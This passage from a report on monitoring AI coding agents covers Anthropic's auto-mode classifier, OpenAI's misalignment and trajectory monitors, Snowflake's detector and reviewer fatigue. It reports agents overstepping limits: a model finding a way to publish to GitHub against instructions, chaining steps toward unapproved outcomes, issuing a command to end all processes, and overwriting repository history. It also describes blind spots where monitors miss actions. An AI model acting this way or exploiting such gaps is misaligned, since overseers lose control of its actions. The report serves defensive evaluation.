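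The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with instructions to block if in doubt. If it decides to block, the same model considers the same material again and reasons step by step before giving a final answer.

| Test | Quick decision only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by employees | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real actions that overstepped the user's request | 6.6% | 17% |
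| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. If one action in 200 were a violation, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 51%, compared with 18% for the monitor in the first section's example.

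In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, asking the agent to clean up a set of proposed code changes does not give it permission to overwrite the repository's history.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return, so a persuasive excuse or a planted instruction cannot sway the decision. The classifier did worse when Anthropic included this material. A version that read only the tool calls missed the fewest violations, but it blocked actions that the user had plainly requested. Without tool results, the classifier lacks some facts. If the agent proposes to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's identifier or made it up.

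When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and looks for another route. The system asks the user to step in only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. If every block interrupted the session, even a 0.4% false-alarm rate would interrupt about a third of sessions with 100 checked actions, assuming errors were independent.

Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a far higher miss rate of 81%, from an outside test with 128 ambiguous scenarios about managing servers and software releases. Many of the risky changes were file edits that never reached the classifier, so a classifier's error rate can leave out violations that bypass it. Because the test used ambiguous cases, it does not show how often auto mode fails in ordinary use.

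Anthropic has since given the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), this reduced the miss rate from 12% to 7% in tests with synthetic attacks by the safety company Apollo Research. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attacks with planted instructions succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. That is weak evidence for the classifier, since only 0.09% succeeded without it. The same test provides stronger evidence about the automatic review in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, because attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.0% of the time without the review and 5.8% with it.

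### Checking while the agent continues

OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor for developers who build agents on the company's models. The monitor reviews the model's reasoning and actions in situations with serious consequences, such as deleting data or sending sensitive information. The review is asynchronous, so the agent keeps working while it happens.

Coverage depends on which of two interfaces the developer's program uses to send requests to the model:

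| Type of request | Monitored | Stopped automatically |
|---|---|---|
| Responses API, with persisted reasoning, WebSockets or compaction | Yes | Yes |
| Responses API, with none of these | Yes | No, but the developer can receive alerts |
| Chat Completions API | No | No |

To stop a conversation, the system has to detect that a new request continues an earlier one. It can do this when the program preserves the model's reasoning between requests, keeps a WebSocket connection open, or uses OpenAI's compaction feature to condense a long conversation.

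When the system stops a conversation, the program receives an error message, and there is no general way to resume it. OpenAI tells developers to send no further actions, keep the records, and ask the person responsible to compare the agent's actions with the intended work. A flag means that the actions need review, not that the agent did anything wrong.

An alarm can come too late to stop the command that triggered it. The model proposes a command, and the developer's program runs it, sends the result back and requests the next step. If the monitor finishes its review after the command has run, it can block only the next request. A single-call deletion like the one at PocketOS would already be complete, although the alarm could still prevent a second deletion.

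OpenAI warns that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. The agent's work may also continue after the system records a block, because the developer's program may still be running commands it has already received. OpenAI publishes no error rates for this monitor and advises developers to keep other safeguards, including human approval for important actions.

### Judging a sequence of actions

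A check that runs alongside the agent can wait until several actions form a pattern. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains why this matters for a model that works unattended for long periods. During limited internal use, the model kept looking for ways around restrictions where earlier models had given up. In one case, OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way to publish them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. In another, it took steps that could each look acceptable alone but together led towards an outcome its overseers would not have approved.

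OpenAI paused internal use of the model and added a monitor that reads the agent's whole trajectory, the sequence of its actions so far. If the agent appears to be bypassing a limit, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user. These users can resume the work after a false alarm, unlike developers whose conversations OpenAI has stopped.

To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, though OpenAI gives no rates. It judged all the remaining misses to be low severity. One of these was a command to end every process the agent had permission to end. The command timed out before it could run, and a severity rating based on the damage it could have done might have been higher.

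### Alarms about authorised work

Whether a sequence of actions is a violation often depends on who authorised it. Snowflake, a cloud data company, reviewed 610 sessions that its detector had flagged in internal data.

| Result of the review | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| Candidate detection | 2 | 0.3% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |

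The confirmed precision is therefore about 3.4%. Even if all 28 unresolved sessions were real detections, it would rise only to 8%. These are Snowflake's own figures, and the company does not present them as the detector's accuracy in production. The detector looks for cyber misuse by users and is not a general monitor for misaligned agents, although in some confirmed cases the agent went beyond its task.

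Most false alarms came from legitimate work that resembles an attack, such as security reviews and permission checks. The detector's confidence poorly predicted which alarms were real, so the reviewers had to examine the original request and evidence of authorisation.

Giving the detector this context can help. In another account of the system, Snowflake describes a trial on about 6,000 sessions by employees who test the company's security. The detector at first found potentially risky activity by every one of these employees, but it raised no alerts once it took into account what they were authorised to do.

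A review of flagged sessions cannot reveal violations the detector missed, because it leaves out every session the detector cleared. In a trial on about 12,000 trajectories from engineering staff, Snowflake had three other models examine every trajectory, including those the detector had judged harmless, and people reviewed the cases on which the models disagreed. The company does not give a miss rate. Checking a random sample of cleared sessions by hand takes a lot of work, because even if reviewers find no violations in 3,000 of them, they can be only 95% confident that the violation rate is below about one in 1,000.

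An easier way to test a monitor is to check whether it catches the incidents that people report. SecurityBrief New Zealand writes that OpenAI's monitor for its internal coding agents flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately. This test doesn't reveal violations that both the monitor and the employees missed.

### Reviewers' time and attention

At a precision of 3.4%, reviewers examine 29 flagged sessions for each confirmed detection. Snowflake says its system processes about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2% of them, or up to 36. If each took 20 minutes to review, reviewers would need up to 12 hours a day. OpenAI's internal monitor sent far fewer cases to people. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that it raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months, or around seven a day, from tens of millions of trajectories. Many came from deliberate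 tests.

Even when reviewers have enough time, they may not pay close attention. Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers approved or refused an agent's actions in a coding exercise. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what was being measured. Partway through, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who saw the command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who saw it after 50 or more requests.

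Such low detection rates can make a review worse than no review. In the earlier example, an action has a 5% chance of being a violation, a miss causes a loss of 100 and a review causes a loss of 1. A reviewer who refuses only 13.6% of violations reduces the expected loss from 5 to about 4.3, but the review adds 1, for a total of 5.3. Under these assumptions, a review is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches more than 20% of violations.

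Having the testers check the commands that the classifier allowed would not have helped much either, because they refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous ones.

The study may understate how careful people are at work, because the testers' mistakes could not damage their own projects. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. But its usage data are consistent with reviewer fatigue. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests for permission, although most of these are probably for safe commands. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. This suggests people examine an occasional larger decision more closely than a long series of small ones.

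Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June 2026. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so part of the difference may come from the kind of work they did in each.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans in August 2026. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans the following week. The company still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.
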